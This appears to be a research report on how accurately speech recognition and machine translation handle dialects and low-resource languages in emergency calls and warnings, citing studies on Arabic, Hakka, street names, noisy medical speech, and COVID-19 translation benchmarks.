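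Most of these errors were substitutions. The three systems replaced 24 to 32 per cent of the characters in Hakka speech and 16 to 21 per cent in Chaoshan with wrong ones. The transcripts therefore have few gaps that would alert a reader to the errors.

The teams also had about three hours of transcribed speech for every dialect, plus public collections, so a modest amount of dialect data did not solve the problem. A call centre could not easily send Hakka speakers to a specialised model either, because the top three systems in the competition's other task, dialect identification, recognised Hakka only 43 per cent of the time.

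Time alone has not closed the gap in English. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) compared notable systems from 2021 to 2025 on several minority varieties of English and found that performance can improve, but the systems still did worse on those varieties than on standard accents.

### What an average hides

Sada-ASR had an overall error rate of 11.69 per cent, the lowest of the twelve systems that Khaled and colleagues compared. Their test contained 120 hours of speech in nine varieties, and Modern Standard Arabic made up 41.6 per cent of it. The overall rate divides all the errors by all the words, so the variety with the most words counts the most. If each variety counts equally, Sada-ASR's error rate is 15.52 per cent.

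| Variety | Hours in the test | Sada-ASR | Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 49.8 | 5.61% | 6.99% |
| Egyptian | 20.2 | 9.48% | 13.26% |
| Omani | 4.8 | 16.07% | 20.37% |
| Syrian | 5.0 | 20.16% | 19.98% |
| Lebanese | 5.0 | 24.96% | 23.05% |
| All words together | 119.9 | 11.69% | 13.51% |
| Nine varieties counted equally | | 15.52% | 16.96% |

People phoning for help speak a dialect rather than Modern Standard Arabic if they can. The average error rate over the eight dialects is 16.8 per cent, three times the rate for the standard form. The overall error rate also depends on how much of the test is in dialect. On a test with 90 per cent standard speech and 10 per cent dialect, the same software would have an error rate of about 6.7 per cent, but it would work no better for a caller in Damascus.

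A buyer who relies on averages can also choose the wrong product. Sada-ASR performs best overall, but Microsoft's system does better on Lebanese and about equally well on Syrian. Khaled and colleagues work for the company that sells Sada-ASR and ran the tests themselves, though they published the results where it did worse and released part of the test set. The test leaves out several dialects, including Iraqi, Sudanese, Yemeni and those of North Africa.

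### When the reference is at fault

When a dialect has no settled spelling, the measured error is also inflated, because scoring counts a word as wrong whenever the software spells it differently from the human transcript used as the reference.

*Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (Bhogale, Javed and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this effect in 22 languages. It compares human transcripts of a set of recordings with a speech model's output for the same recordings, corrected by experienced transcribers. If spelling were settled, the two versions should almost match, but the average word error rate between them was 20.4 per cent.

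Spelling is one cause, but Bhogale and colleagues also found human mistakes and ambiguous audio. People who correct a machine's transcript can miss its errors, because reading a word makes them more likely to hear it. Harrington and colleagues, who have extensive training in phonetics, missed several errors when they first corrected Whisper's output. Some of the 20.4 per cent may therefore be machine errors that the transcribers missed.

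One remedy is to collect several transcripts of each recording and score the software against the closest one. Researchers introduced this method for dialectal Arabic, but it is expensive, and a handful of transcripts won't include every acceptable spelling. Bhogale and colleagues instead had a language model list the permitted spellings of each word, and native speakers corrected the lists. In English, for example, a list would include both "catalogue" and "catalog". Correcting the lists took 1.2 minutes per recording, half the time needed for a new transcript.

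The new scoring lowered the best model's error rate by 6.3 points on average. The rate fell from 30.1 to 16.0 per cent in Malayalam, where writers can join or split many words, and from 11.7 to 8.1 per cent in Marathi, which has more settled spelling. The gap between that model and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shrank from 18.1 to 11.5 points, so nearly two thirds of it was not due to the old scoring. Systems still make more errors on difficult recordings when the scoring accepts permitted spellings. In *Vimarsha* (2026), which also scores this way, the best systems' error rates rose from about 10–15 per cent to 27–34 per cent on audio from everyday settings.

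The share of measured error that comes from counting valid alternatives as mistakes varies across dialects. Swiss Germans speak dialect but mostly write Standard German, so a correct transcript may use a different tense or conjunction from the reference. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports an error rate of 25.6 per cent, or 13.8 per cent on an adjusted measure. In the Bavarian stories, weighting each type of word by how common it is suggests that about a third of the mismatches were valid alternatives and the rest were errors.

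Spelling seems to explain less of the dialect gap in Arabic. A variant spelling usually changes only a letter or two, so if spelling were the main cause, the gap should shrink when errors are counted by letter instead of by word. In Sada-ASR's results it grows. The error rate for Lebanese is 4.4 times that for Modern Standard Arabic by word, and 5.2 times by letter.

Transcripts can also be scored on whether they preserve the meaning. *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which people gave dialect transcripts two scores, a strict one for getting the content entirely correct and a lenient one that allowed different wording with the same meaning. *WAXAL* (2026), which describes a collection of speech in 19 African languages, uses a cheaper method. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave each transcript 1 if it fully preserved the meaning, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it lost the meaning,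 and native speakers' ratings largely agreed. The transcripts averaged 0.67.

Transcripts can also score worse when they are judged on meaning. Research on German dialects, cited in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, found a difference of 14 to 38 points between how often transcripts kept the keywords and how often they kept the meaning of the sentence. Emergency software that raises an alert at the word "fire" could pass a keyword test and still give the dispatcher a sentence that makes no sense.

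English has a settled spelling, so inconsistent spelling can't explain the errors that systems make on its dialects. Harrington and colleagues checked every substitution in their British transcripts and judged that 88.5 per cent had lost the original meaning, although not always in a way that mattered. About a quarter of the substitutions made sense and sounded like what the speaker had said, which makes them the hardest for a human checker to catch. For example, one man said "I did look at that", but the transcript read "I didn't look at that".

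## How well does speech recognition work on emergency calls?

The best speech recognition systems get about 2 per cent of words wrong in read speech and 5 to 12 per cent in spontaneous speech, according to Harrington and colleagues. Few results on real emergency calls have been published, and the error rates from Norway are far higher. In *Automatic Transcription of Norwegian Medical Emergency Calls*, Persia, Lundervold and colleagues tested a version of Whisper from Norway's National Library and measured a word error rate of 83 per cent, which fell only to 78 per cent after fine-tuning on emergency calls. The figures are rough because the test had just nine recordings, but a transcript with most of its words wrong is of little use to a dispatcher.

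Fine-tuning taught the model some of the vocabulary. The original model transcribed the start of one call as the nonsense words *jrmk villeggesen hei legeåsen*, while the fine-tuned model produced *AMK, innleggelsen. Hei, legevakten*, in which two health services greet each other by name.

### What an emergency adds to dialect

Callers may shout, cry or gasp for breath while someone else talks over them or a television plays. Harrington and colleagues list emotion, noise, overlapping speech and distance from the microphone among the factors that raise error rates. Helse Bergen, a Norwegian hospital trust, says emergency calls also contain many uncommon words, such as addresses, names and medical terms.

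Traditional phone lines also cut out sound below about 300 hertz and above about 3,400 hertz, and much of the difference between an *s* and an *f* lies above that range. Some companies sell models tuned to telephone audio for this reason.

Older people are more likely to fall or have a heart attack, and in many places they are more likely to speak a dialect or minority language. In Taiwan, 65 per cent of people aged 65 and over mainly speak Taiwanese Hokkien, compared with 32 per cent of everyone aged six and over, according to census figures in *TaigiSpeech*.

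Callers also give very short answers, such as a single street name, which leave the software no surrounding words to use as context. *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024) found slightly higher error rates on shorter transmissions, though fine-tuning weakened the link. The off-the-shelf models had the most trouble with code words such as "robert", which meant the night shift, and with digits, where an error in a house number can send a crew to the wrong address.

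### Street names

Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, tested how well 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft transcribe street names. They recruited 78 people in the United States. Nineteen named English as their only primary language, 49 named English and at least one other, and ten named only other languages. Each person recorded the phrase "I'm on" followed by the name of each of 29 San Francisco boulevards, such as Geary or Cesar Chavez.

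The scoring ignored spelling differences that don't change the sound, so "Caesar Chavez" counted as correct. The models still got the street name wrong 44 per cent of the time on average. Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a summary from the company where Zhou works, gives 39 per cent. Whisper's largest model got 27 per cent of the names wrong, although its overall word error rate was 14 per cent. The overall rate weights all words equally, including street names and words like "I'm" and "on".

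Zhou and colleagues then checked whether the models lacked context. Telling the models that the speaker was about to give an address barely helped. Giving them the full list of 29 names raised average accuracy to 76 per cent, so about a quarter of the answers were still wrong even when the models only had to pick from the list.

Average accuracy was 64 per cent for people whose only primary language was English and 46 per cent for people with a different primary language. The lower figure seems to cover only the ten people who did not name English at all, since that best fits the overall average. Accuracy was also low in a larger test, in which 97 people with primary languages other than English made 3,600 recordings of street names from 12 American cities. The Whisper models were right only about 24 per cent of the time.

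To measure how far off the locations would be, Zhou and colleagues looked up transcripts from one small model, Whisper-Base, in Google Maps, which corrects some misspellings. The places it found were on average 1.26 miles by road from the right ones for English speakers and 2.4 miles for the others. At San Francisco's average traffic speed, those distances mean delays of about five and ten minutes. They left out names that Google Maps could not find and places more than 20 miles away, assuming that a person would notice those errors.

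These delays come from a scenario about taxis, and a 911 dispatcher would normally read the address back. Whisper-Base also makes many more mistakes than the best models, and the participants may not have known the streets, whereas people calling from home usually know their street's name. On the other hand, the participants were calm and read from a prompt.

Newer systems still have more trouble with names than with other words. In Mansoor and colleagues' November 2026 test of dictation systems, Gemini got 96.9 per cent of ordinary words right and 93.4 per cent of names. Deepgram got 91.1 and 81.4 per cent.

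A correct transcript can also lead to a wrong address, because another program has to decide which words are the street and which are the town. *Named Entity Recognition for Address Extraction in Speech-to-Text Transcriptions Using Synthetic Data* (2024) reports that its model most often mistook a town for a street, typically when the town came first. The developers trained the model on addresses in varied orders and made it less dependent on capital letters. Its final accuracy was 93 per cent.

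### Teaching a model the street names

Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with synthetic data. They first used XTTS, a free voice-cloning program, to copy people who speak English with a foreign accent. The clones kept the voice but had an American or British accent. So they had XTTS speak sentences in another language that included the English street name, as in *Estoy en Washington*. XTTS then pronounced "Washington" the way a Spanish speaker might. The researchers extracted the street name, checked each clip by hand and repeated the process in 16 languages.

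Fine-tuning Whisper-Base on fewer than 1,000 of these clips raised its accuracy on real recordings by a relative 116 per cent for people who had not named English and 60 per cent for people who had named English and another language. Training on clips in all 16 languages helped more than training on clips in any one language. The model also improved on Vietnamese speakers, although XTTS does not support Vietnamese.

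The gain depended on training the model on the same street names used in the test. When the names differed, overall accuracy hardly changed. Speakers whom the original model had transcribed least accurately did improve, but their very low scores had more room to rise than to fall. A city would therefore need to make audio clips of its own street names, which is feasible because many cities publish a full list. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on emergency calls.

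### Noise and medical terms

In *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025) tested six systems on German speech of the kind paramedics hear. They used a speech synthesiser to read 99 invented emergency dialogues aloud, then added each of four background noises: people talking indoors, road traffic, a crowded public space such as a station, and the inside of an ambulance. They played each noise at five levels, from 18 decibels quieter than the speech to 2 decibels louder, which gave 1,980 recordings.

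Besides the ordinary word error rate, they calculated a *medical word error rate*, which counts only errors that involve diagnoses, procedures or drugs. A program compared each misrecognised word with German lists of such terms and counted it as medical if its spelling was close enough to one of them.

The best system on both measures was recapp, a Swiss commercial product. The table shows how many percentage points higher the other systems' error rates were than recapp's, after adjusting for the type and level of noise.

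| System | All words | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper v3 Turbo | +2.6 | +2.6 |
| Whisper v3 Medium | +3.9 | +4.0 |
| Whisper v3 Large | +7.5 | +3.5 |
| Vosk, a free system that runs offline | +15.6 | +8.3 |
| Whisper v2 fine-tuned on RescueSpeech | +51.8 | +34.4 |

Whisper's large model made more errors overall than the medium model but fewer on medical terms, so a service that compared only overall error rates might choose the wrong model.

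Crowd noise caused the most errors. Compared with traffic noise, it raised the overall error rate by 7.9 points and the medical error rate by 6.7. Ambulance noise added 1.9 points to both, and people talking in the background added less than one. The level of the noise mattered more than its type. Error rates barely changed until the speech was only about 3 decibels louder than the noise. At that point they were 6 points higher than at the quietest noise level. When the noise was louder than the speech, they were almost 20 points higher. In crowd noise, some systems transcribed "intravenous" as "intranasal" and "oxygen mask" as "oxygen mass".

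The medical rate leaves out words such as "collapsed" and "no pulse" because Moser and colleagues wanted software to fill in ambulance reports, which use formal terms. A call centre would need a list made up mostly of such everyday words, since a frightened relative is more likely to say that someone has collapsed than to name a diagnosis. The synthetic voices also lack the hesitation, pain and distress of real speakers, so error rates could be higher on real recordings.

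### Speech collected for emergencies

The weakest system in the table received extra training on *RescueSpeech* (Sagar, Ravanelli and colleagues, 2023), a public collection of German speech from rescue exercises. The recordings are of real firefighters talking to each other over microphones and radios during simulated fires and explosions. The collection has 2,412 sentences, totaling only 1.6 hours. All the speakers are native German speakers, and none is a member of the public calling for help.

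Sagar and colleagues tested a large Whisper model on these recordings before and after fine-tuning. Its word error rate on the original recordings fell from 27 to 23 per cent. On copies with added sirens, helicopters, engines, heavy breathing and radio static, the rate was 51 per cent before fine-tuning. The best result on these copies, 45 per cent, came from training a noise-removal program together with the speech recogniser.

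The extra training helped on the firefighters' own speech but apparently not on Moser and colleagues' dialogues. Moser and colleagues attribute this to the small, uniform dataset, and note that recapp, which is also based on Whisper, was trained on thousands of hours of Swiss German and standard German. Recording length may also have played a part, since the firefighters' sentences last 2.4 seconds on average, while the dialogues have about 1,670 words each.

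*TaigiSpeech* has 3,079 recordings of 21 Taiwanese Hokkien speakers, aged 54 to 78, saying what they would say in an imagined situation, such as a fall on the stairs. Half are calls for help with a fall, pain, trouble breathing or a general emergency. The rest are everyday requests, such as turning on a light. The recordings come from quiet rooms, not phone calls.

Because 21 people are too few to train a system, the developers also searched about 7,000 hours of Taiwanese television drama. The dialogue is in Hokkien but the subtitles are in Mandarin, so they could search for words like "help" and have a language model judge whether each scene fitted. Of 3,017 subtitles with words linked to falls, only 165 were about someone who had fallen and needed help. They found 121 clips of breathing emergencies.

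The best model trained on the drama clips sorted other drama clips into four kinds of emergency and "no emergency" with 92 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 70 per cent on the older speakers, where always answering "no emergency" would have scored 50 per cent. Training on television actors evidently does not prepare a model well for the people who will use the system.

After fine-tuning on 1,600 recordings from ten of the older speakers, one model recognised all eight kinds of request with 90 per cent accuracy in six new speakers. The same model scored 87 per cent without any drama clips, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the improvement therefore came from a few hours of the older speakers' recordings.

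These models classify the sound directly, without transcribing it. The developers also tried transcribing the speech first and passing the text to a language model. This approach reached 74 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR and 34 per cent with Whisper's large model. They did not fine-tune the transcription systems, so the comparison favours the direct method. Direct classification could be useful for a language without an agreed spelling, but it cannot give a dispatcher the caller's address.

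### Call centres and their dialects

In December 2022, the fire headquarters of Gyeongnam, a South Korean province with a strong regional dialect, began using speech recognition to transcribe calls to 119, the fire and ambulance number. Lee reports in *Understands Dialects... Gyeongnam Fire Headquarters Begins AI-Based 119 Emergency Call Reception* that the headquarters had trained the system on recordings of local calls to capture the dialect and intonation. A call handler said that staff had often had to ask for an address several times, and that the software helped them send fire engines sooner. The headquarters expected to save more than ten seconds per dispatch but gave no error rate.

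In March 2025, Seoul began testing an AI call-taker that can answer up to 240 calls at once when a disaster overwhelms the lines, according to Smart City Korea (2025). It asks what has happened and where, and passes urgent callers to a person first. Staff monitor its answers in real time, and the city planned an outside check of its reliability. The fire service in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, has added speech recognition and interpreting for foreign callers, according to Smart City Korea (2026).

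Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) also tested software on calls to 119, South Korea's emergency number, from Seoul, Sejong and Jeju, an island whose traditional language many mainland Koreans cannot follow. They transcribed the calls automatically and trained a model to detect cardiac arrests in the text. The model detected them 15 seconds sooner than the dispatchers and scored 79 per cent on a measure that combines the share of arrests it caught with the share of its alarms that were right. That score pools the three regions, so the result for Jeju alone could be much worse.

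No fire or ambulance service in South Korea, Japan, China, Norway or Switzerland appears to have published error rates by dialect for its emergency calls. Persia and colleagues report a single error rate for all their Norwegian calls, and Moser and colleagues' Swiss test used synthetic voices. Liao and colleagues tested recognition on 16 Chinese dialect groups, but not on emergency calls. In June 2026, Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency was still inviting companies to propose ways of using AI on 119 calls (*消防の課題を解決する AIを活用した技術提案の募集*, 2026).

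The nearest measured result comes from simulated emergency medical speech in Austria. Falle (2026), in *Austrian Dialect in ASR*, made 1,765 recordings, mostly in Carinthian dialect. The speech recognition model Parakeet had a word error rate of 30 per cent on them, compared with 12 per cent on standard German medical speech. Fine-tuning cut the dialect rate to 6.5 per cent, and adding synthetic medical speech in standard German cut it further to 4.7 per cent. Whisper hardly improved, perhaps because Falle fine-tuned it by a different method. Even the best version made medical errors in 9 per cent of its transcripts. This was a small master's project, and real callers would be harder to transcribe than simulated ones.

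Training on a dialect can also introduce new errors. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025), a British project on public services for vulnerable people, found that its fine-tuned models sometimes followed the sounds of an accent too closely and got the meaning of the sentence wrong. One transcribed the name Courtney as "court name", and another transcribed "snowing" as "now ending". A call centre that adapts its software to local speech should therefore test it again on names and addresses before using it.

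## Is machine translation good enough for emergencies in low-resource languages?

Machine translation can now produce understandable English from health information in most of the low-resource languages that researchers have tested. It is much less reliable when translating from English, which is the direction warnings and advice have to go. Most of the evidence comes from a single set of sentences about COVID-19.

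### The COVID-19 test set

On 20 March 2020, nine days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, people from Translators without Borders, two universities and several technology companies met to plan a translation project. By July 2020, translators had put 3,071 English sentences into 35 languages, later increased to 37 (Anastasopoulos, Cattelan and colleagues, 2020, *TICO-19*). Half of the sentences come from Wikipedia and about 30 per cent from six scientific articles. The rest are travel advice, news, official announcements and 141 phrases from medical conversations, such as "are you having any shortness of breath?"

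Translators without Borders, a nonprofit that translates for aid groups, had the most influence on the choice of languages. It classed a language as *priority* if the nonprofit was receiving many requests for translations into that language, or if the language mattered to partners such as the Red Cross. The 20 priority languages include Amharic, Dinka, Hausa, Somali and Zulu in Africa, and Dari, Khmer, Nepali, Pashto and two varieties of Kurdish in Asia. The set also has nine *pivot* languages that serve as common languages across large areas, such as Arabic, French and Swahili, and eight *important* Asian languages with millions of speakers, such as Bengali and Urdu.

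Professionals translated each document, and where the project could find editors with medical knowledge, they checked every sentence. Reviewers then rechecked 558 sentences, and translators revised the translations in each language until they scored above 95 per cent. Somali, Khmer and Amharic needed several rounds, mostly because translators without medical training misread the English or translated it word for word. Dinka translators were so hard to find that the project skipped the editing for that language. Low scores in Dinka may therefore partly reflect the quality of the human translations.

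Anastasopoulos and colleagues also ran the free translation systems then available on their sentences. Translations from English had BLEU scores of 48.7 for Latin American Spanish, 7.9 for Lingala (a major language of the Congo region) and 3.0 for Ganda. For Tigrinya, Dinka and Nigerian Fulfulde, they found neither a ready-made system nor enough data to train one.

### Supported languages and usable translations

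In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested what a responder could use today. They ran the same 2,100 test sentences through Google's and Microsoft's translation services in 2023, 2025 and 2026. In 2026 they added five large language models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. They left out Nuer and Congolese Swahili because of problems with the data files.

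In 2020, more than half of the languages had no commercial translation system, but now all but one have at least one. Bansal and colleagues call a translation usable if it reaches both a BLEU score of 30 and a chrF++ score of 45, borderline if it reaches only one of these thresholds, and unusable if it reaches neither.

The table gives the best system's scores for Swahili (a pivot language) and nine priority languages. Each cell lists BLEU, then chrF++.

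| Language | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 37 / 62, usable | 48 / 68, usable |
| Lingala | 44 / 66, usable | 31 / 52, usable |
| Khmer | 67 / 62, usable | 45 / 68, usable |
| Hausa | 29 / 53, borderline | 40 / 60, usable |
| Somali | 18 / 47, borderline | 40 / 59, usable |
| Amharic | 13 / 36, unusable | 38 / 61, usable |
| Tigrinya (Ethiopian) | 7 / 25, unusable | 31 / 56, usable |
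| Nigerian Fulfulde | 5 / 24, unusable | 26 / 47, borderline |
| Kanuri | 5 / 30, unusable | 24 / 46, borderline |
| Dinka | 4 / 25, unusable | 14 / 34, unusable |

Bansal and colleagues report machine translation scores for 19 priority varieties, counting Eritrean and Ethiopian Tigrinya separately. From English, only Lingala and Khmer have a usable system, while eight varieties are borderline and nine are unusable. Into English, 14 are usable with the best system for each variety, four are borderline and only Dinka is unusable. They put the usable share into English at about half, which is closer to what someone would get by using one system for every variety. GPT-5.4, for example, is usable for ten.

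Khmer and Lingala, the two priority languages with apparently usable translation from English, both need a caveat. Khmer doesn't put spaces between words, so the scoring compared characters instead, which tends to inflate the result. For Lingala, Microsoft's system scored 28 BLEU points above the next best. Google's fails both thresholds, so an aid worker who used Google Translate out of habit would get unusable Lingala text.

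The problem also affects widely spoken languages. Bengali has more than 200 million speakers, but the best BLEU score for translating English into Bengali is 21. Hindi, Indonesian and the other pivot languages are usable in both directions with at least one system.

### Wrong varieties and invented sentences

Kurmanji and Sorani are the two main varieties of Kurdish. In the test, Kurmanji is written in Latin script and Sorani in Arabic script. When Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini for Kurmanji, both produced Sorani. The smaller, cheaper GPT-5.4-mini produced Kurmanji in the right script. An official who reads no Kurdish could not easily notice the mistake before sending out a warning that many recipients could not read.

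The systems had trouble with Dinka, Kanuri and Fulfulde throughout. Microsoft doesn't offer translation for them. Gemini returned nothing for 55 per cent of the sentences it was meant to translate into Dinka and 79 per cent of those into Kanuri. For 45 per cent of the Dinka sentences, Claude returned a statement that it could not translate them reliably.

Bansal and colleagues count these refusals as failures, but they are better than other failures because they show the user that a human has to step in. Météo, which translated Canadian weather reports between English and French from 1977 to 2001, relied on such refusals. *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym, 2026) cites an early report that Météo translated about 80 per cent of the material and sent the rest to people.

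Invented text is much more dangerous because it often reads well. GPT-5.4 translated a Kanuri sentence about time limits on surveillance as one about people having ten fingers and ten toes. GPT-4o translated the Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" as a call to get ready for prayer. Gemini often translated the Fulfulde for "fever" as "frog". Gemini also turned a Dinka note that the World Health Organization does not recommend coveralls into a claim that the organisation had not yet approved masks.

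These examples come from the languages with the weakest translation, but serious errors also occur in languages that are translated better. Translating from Lingala, Gemini wrote that Pakistan would launch a person into space with China, when the original said Pakistan would not evacuate its citizens from China.

The OpenAI models' content filters, which are meant to block things like hate speech, also withheld harmless pandemic sentences. When GPT-5.4 translated into English, the filters blocked 27 per cent of the Lingala sentences and 18 per cent of the Ganda ones. Bansal and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filters were misfiring or had caught offensive mistranslations, but in both cases the responder gets no translation.

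### Why out of English is the weaker direction

A system that translates from Somali to English has to recognise Somali words, but it writes in English, which has by far the most training text. To translate into Somali, it has to choose the right Somali words, endings and word order based on far fewer examples. It may recognise a word it has seen a few times but still be unable to use it correctly in a new sentence.

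Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Zulu often expresses in one word what English says in several, and BLEU gives no credit for a long word with one wrong ending. Google's BLEU score is 20 from English into Zulu and 50 from Zulu into English. On chrF++, which gives credit for partly correct words, the scores are 54 and 68, so the gap is much smaller but still there.

Mistakes are also harder to catch in the weaker direction, translation into the low-resource language. A dispatcher who receives a garbled translation can notice the problem, ask the caller again or compare it with other reports. Someone who receives a translated warning usually has only the translation. The official who sent it typically can't read the language and may not hear about a mistake until people have acted on it.

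### Scores that change without notice

A test of a commercial translation service is out of date as soon as the company changes the system. Google's chrF++ score from Somali into English was 57.5 in 2023, 37.1 in 2025 and 59.4 in 2026. An agency that relied in 2025 on a 2023 test would have been using a system that failed both thresholds. Google's score from Kurmanji into English rose from 47.1 in 2025 to 63.6 in 2026.

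Microsoft's translations out of English got worse in almost every language between 2023 and 2025, then mostly recovered by 2026, with a few exceptions. Somali scored 53.0 in both 2023 and 2025 but fell to 44.9 in 2026, going from borderline to unusable. Pashto fell from 46.6 to 39.5 from 2023 to 2026. Hausa improved throughout, from 40.9 to 53.4.

Language models are also changing quickly, and comparing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4 gives some idea of how much a newer model helps. Both handle 13 priority languages in both directions. Excluding Khmer, which is scored differently, the average chrF++ score rose from 53 to 57 into English and from 40 to 45 out of English. BLEU rose from 30 to 35 into English, but only from 13.6 to 14.3 out of English, which is less than half the threshold.

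Those figures probably understate what language models can do now. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since, and the figures cover only small, cheap models from two of the three companies. Bansal and colleagues also switched off the GPT-5.4 models' reasoning, the step-by-step working before an answer, because in low-resource languages it was slow and expensive and often produced a blank response. But an agency can't assume that this year's model has overcome the problems in its language, because gains so far have been uneven across languages.

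### Models an agency can run itself

Users can avoid surprise changes by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines. The model stays the same until they replace it, works without an internet connection and keeps sensitive messages on those machines. Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested four open-weight models on the same COVID-19 sentences in 30 languages: NLLB-200, Meta's dedicated translation model for about 200 languages; X-ALMA, a language model adapted for translation; Aya-101, a language model built to cover 101 languages; and Llama 3.2, a small general-purpose language model.

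The scores are in spBLEU, a version of BLEU that compares pieces of words, so they aren't on quite the same scale as Bansal and colleagues'.

| Model | Average out of English | Average into English |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (1.2B version) | 32.4 | 41.4 |
| Aya-101 | 22.4 | 33.4 |
| X-ALMA | 16.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B version) | 7.4 | 14.2 |

Three of the four models translate better into English than from it, as the commercial systems do. Llama officially supports eight languages, and its scores drop towards zero for most of the others.

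The scores for single languages need more caution. NLLB is listed at 5.6 into Latin American Spanish, one of the easiest target languages, but at 45.0 into Nigerian Fulfulde, where no commercial system scored above 5 on ordinary BLEU. It is listed at 3.2 into Dari but 58.1 into Western Persian, a very close relative. X-ALMA's results have similar oddities. Most likely, some scores were placed beside the wrong language.

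If rows were swapped, the averages over all 30 languages would still be correct, because swapping rows doesn't change a total. But the finding that NLLB performs evenly across regions would not hold, and neither would any ranking of languages. Several of NLLB's chrF++ scores also repeat the spBLEU score, so the chrF++ averages are unreliable too. An aid group choosing a model for Somali or Kinyarwanda should run its own test rather than rely on that language's row. It could also fine-tune the model on crisis text, which may help a good deal.

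### How far to trust the thresholds

The threshold of 30 comes from a rule of thumb in Google's documentation, which describes BLEU scores of 30 to 40 as understandable to good. The threshold of 45 comes from the NLLB team, which used it as a minimum in work on detecting toxic text. Neither has much to do with emergencies, and Bansal and colleagues call them somewhat arbitrary. Ticona and Anastasopoulos are stricter and ask for an spBLEU above 40 for monitoring a situation and above 50 for addressing the public.

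To check their thresholds, Bansal and colleagues had four people rate English translations from Hindi, Lingala, Eritrean Tigrinya and Dinka against the original English sentences. The scale ran from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning just usable in a crisis.

| Source language and system | Average mark | Sentences marked 3 or higher | Sentences with a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Gemini | 4.8 | 98–100% | 0–2% |
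| Lingala, Gemini | 3.6 | 81% | 7% |
| Lingala, Microsoft | 3.6 | 76% | 7% |
| Eritrean Tigrinya, Gemini | 3.7 | 85% | 7% |
| Eritrean Tigrinya, Microsoft | 3.1 | 66% | 11% |
| Dinka, Gemini | 1.8 | 19–33% | 38–60% |

The marks closely tracked the automatic scores. A mark of 3 corresponded to a chrF++ score of 45.1, almost exactly the chrF++ threshold, and to a BLEU score of 23.5, well below the BLEU threshold. These figures come from only seven combinations of language and system, all translating into English. Nobody checked translations out of English, where a shared BLEU threshold is hardest to defend because scores in different target languages aren't strictly comparable.

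The thresholds affect how many languages pass, but not which translation direction is weaker. The table applies three rules to the best system for each of the 19 priority varieties.

| Rule | Usable out of English | Usable into English |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU 30 and chrF++ 45 | 2 | 14 |
| BLEU 23.5 and chrF++ 45.1 | 4 | 18 |
| chrF++ 45 alone | 10 | 18 |

"Usable" also describes average quality. Microsoft's Lingala-to-English translation passes both thresholds, but the readers found a quarter of its sentences unusable and one in fourteen critically wrong. If critical errors fell at random, a ten-sentence message would have about an even chance of containing at least one.

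Scores on the test set may overstate how well the systems translate. It has been public since 2020, and companies train on huge amounts of text from the web, so some models may have seen the sentences before. Bansal and colleagues looked for signs of this in Spanish. GPT-5.4 had a BLEU score of 59 on the scientific articles and 61 on the news, which are public, and 45 on the medical conversations, which they describe as not public. The model could have memorised some of the public text, but it could also be better at translating encyclopaedia prose than conversation. Some of the samples are also small (66 news sentences, for example).

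The test sentences are also narrow in content. Only about 5 per cent are conversational, and all are clean, correctly spelled and about a pandemic, so none are text messages from people stranded by a flood.

### Text that the models had not seen

*OpenWHO* (Merx, Suominen and colleagues, 2025) presents a corpus of 26,824 sentence pairs in more than 20 languages. The text comes from online courses that the World Health Organization ran for health workers and the public from 2017 to 2024, on topics such as Ebola, vaccination and emergency preparedness. The courses were behind a login, so web crawlers could not easily reach them. Merx and colleagues searched two large web collections and Google for sentences from the courses and found none. Six of the low-resource languages have over 1,000 sentences each, and the figure of about 200 per language that Ticona and Anastasopoulos give is the minimum.

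In the test, models translated one course, on hand hygiene, from English into nine languages, including Somali, Sinhala, Armenian and Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average chrF++ score of 55.3, compared with 50.5 for the largest version of NLLB, 49.4 for DeepSeek-V3 and 48.0 for Gemma 3. The comparison with NLLB leaves out Tetun, which NLLB doesn't support. All four models scored about 60 in French, Russian and Spanish, so the low-resource languages trailed by 7 to 12 points.

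These averages are above 45, better than the COVID-19 results would suggest. However, the test leaves out the hardest priority languages, and several of the nine it covers, such as Macedonian and Kazakh, have far more written text than Dinka or Kanuri.

Gemini's lead over NLLB came entirely from translating the whole document at once. When both models translated one sentence at a time, their scores were within 1.5 points of each other. Bansal and colleagues asked the models for a single line of output, so their results may understate how well language models translate a long leaflet. Whole-document translation wouldn't help with a text alert of one or two sentences.

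A language model also sorted the errors by type. Gemini made fewer critical errors than NLLB and chose wrong terms less often, but it left out more of the original. Readers may notice a strange word, but they usually can't tell that an instruction is missing.

### From correct sentences to safe messages

Emergency departments give patients discharge instructions, which explain how to look after a wound or when to come back. People read them alone and act on them, as they do with public warnings, and researchers have tested machine translation on them more than on any other kind of emergency text.

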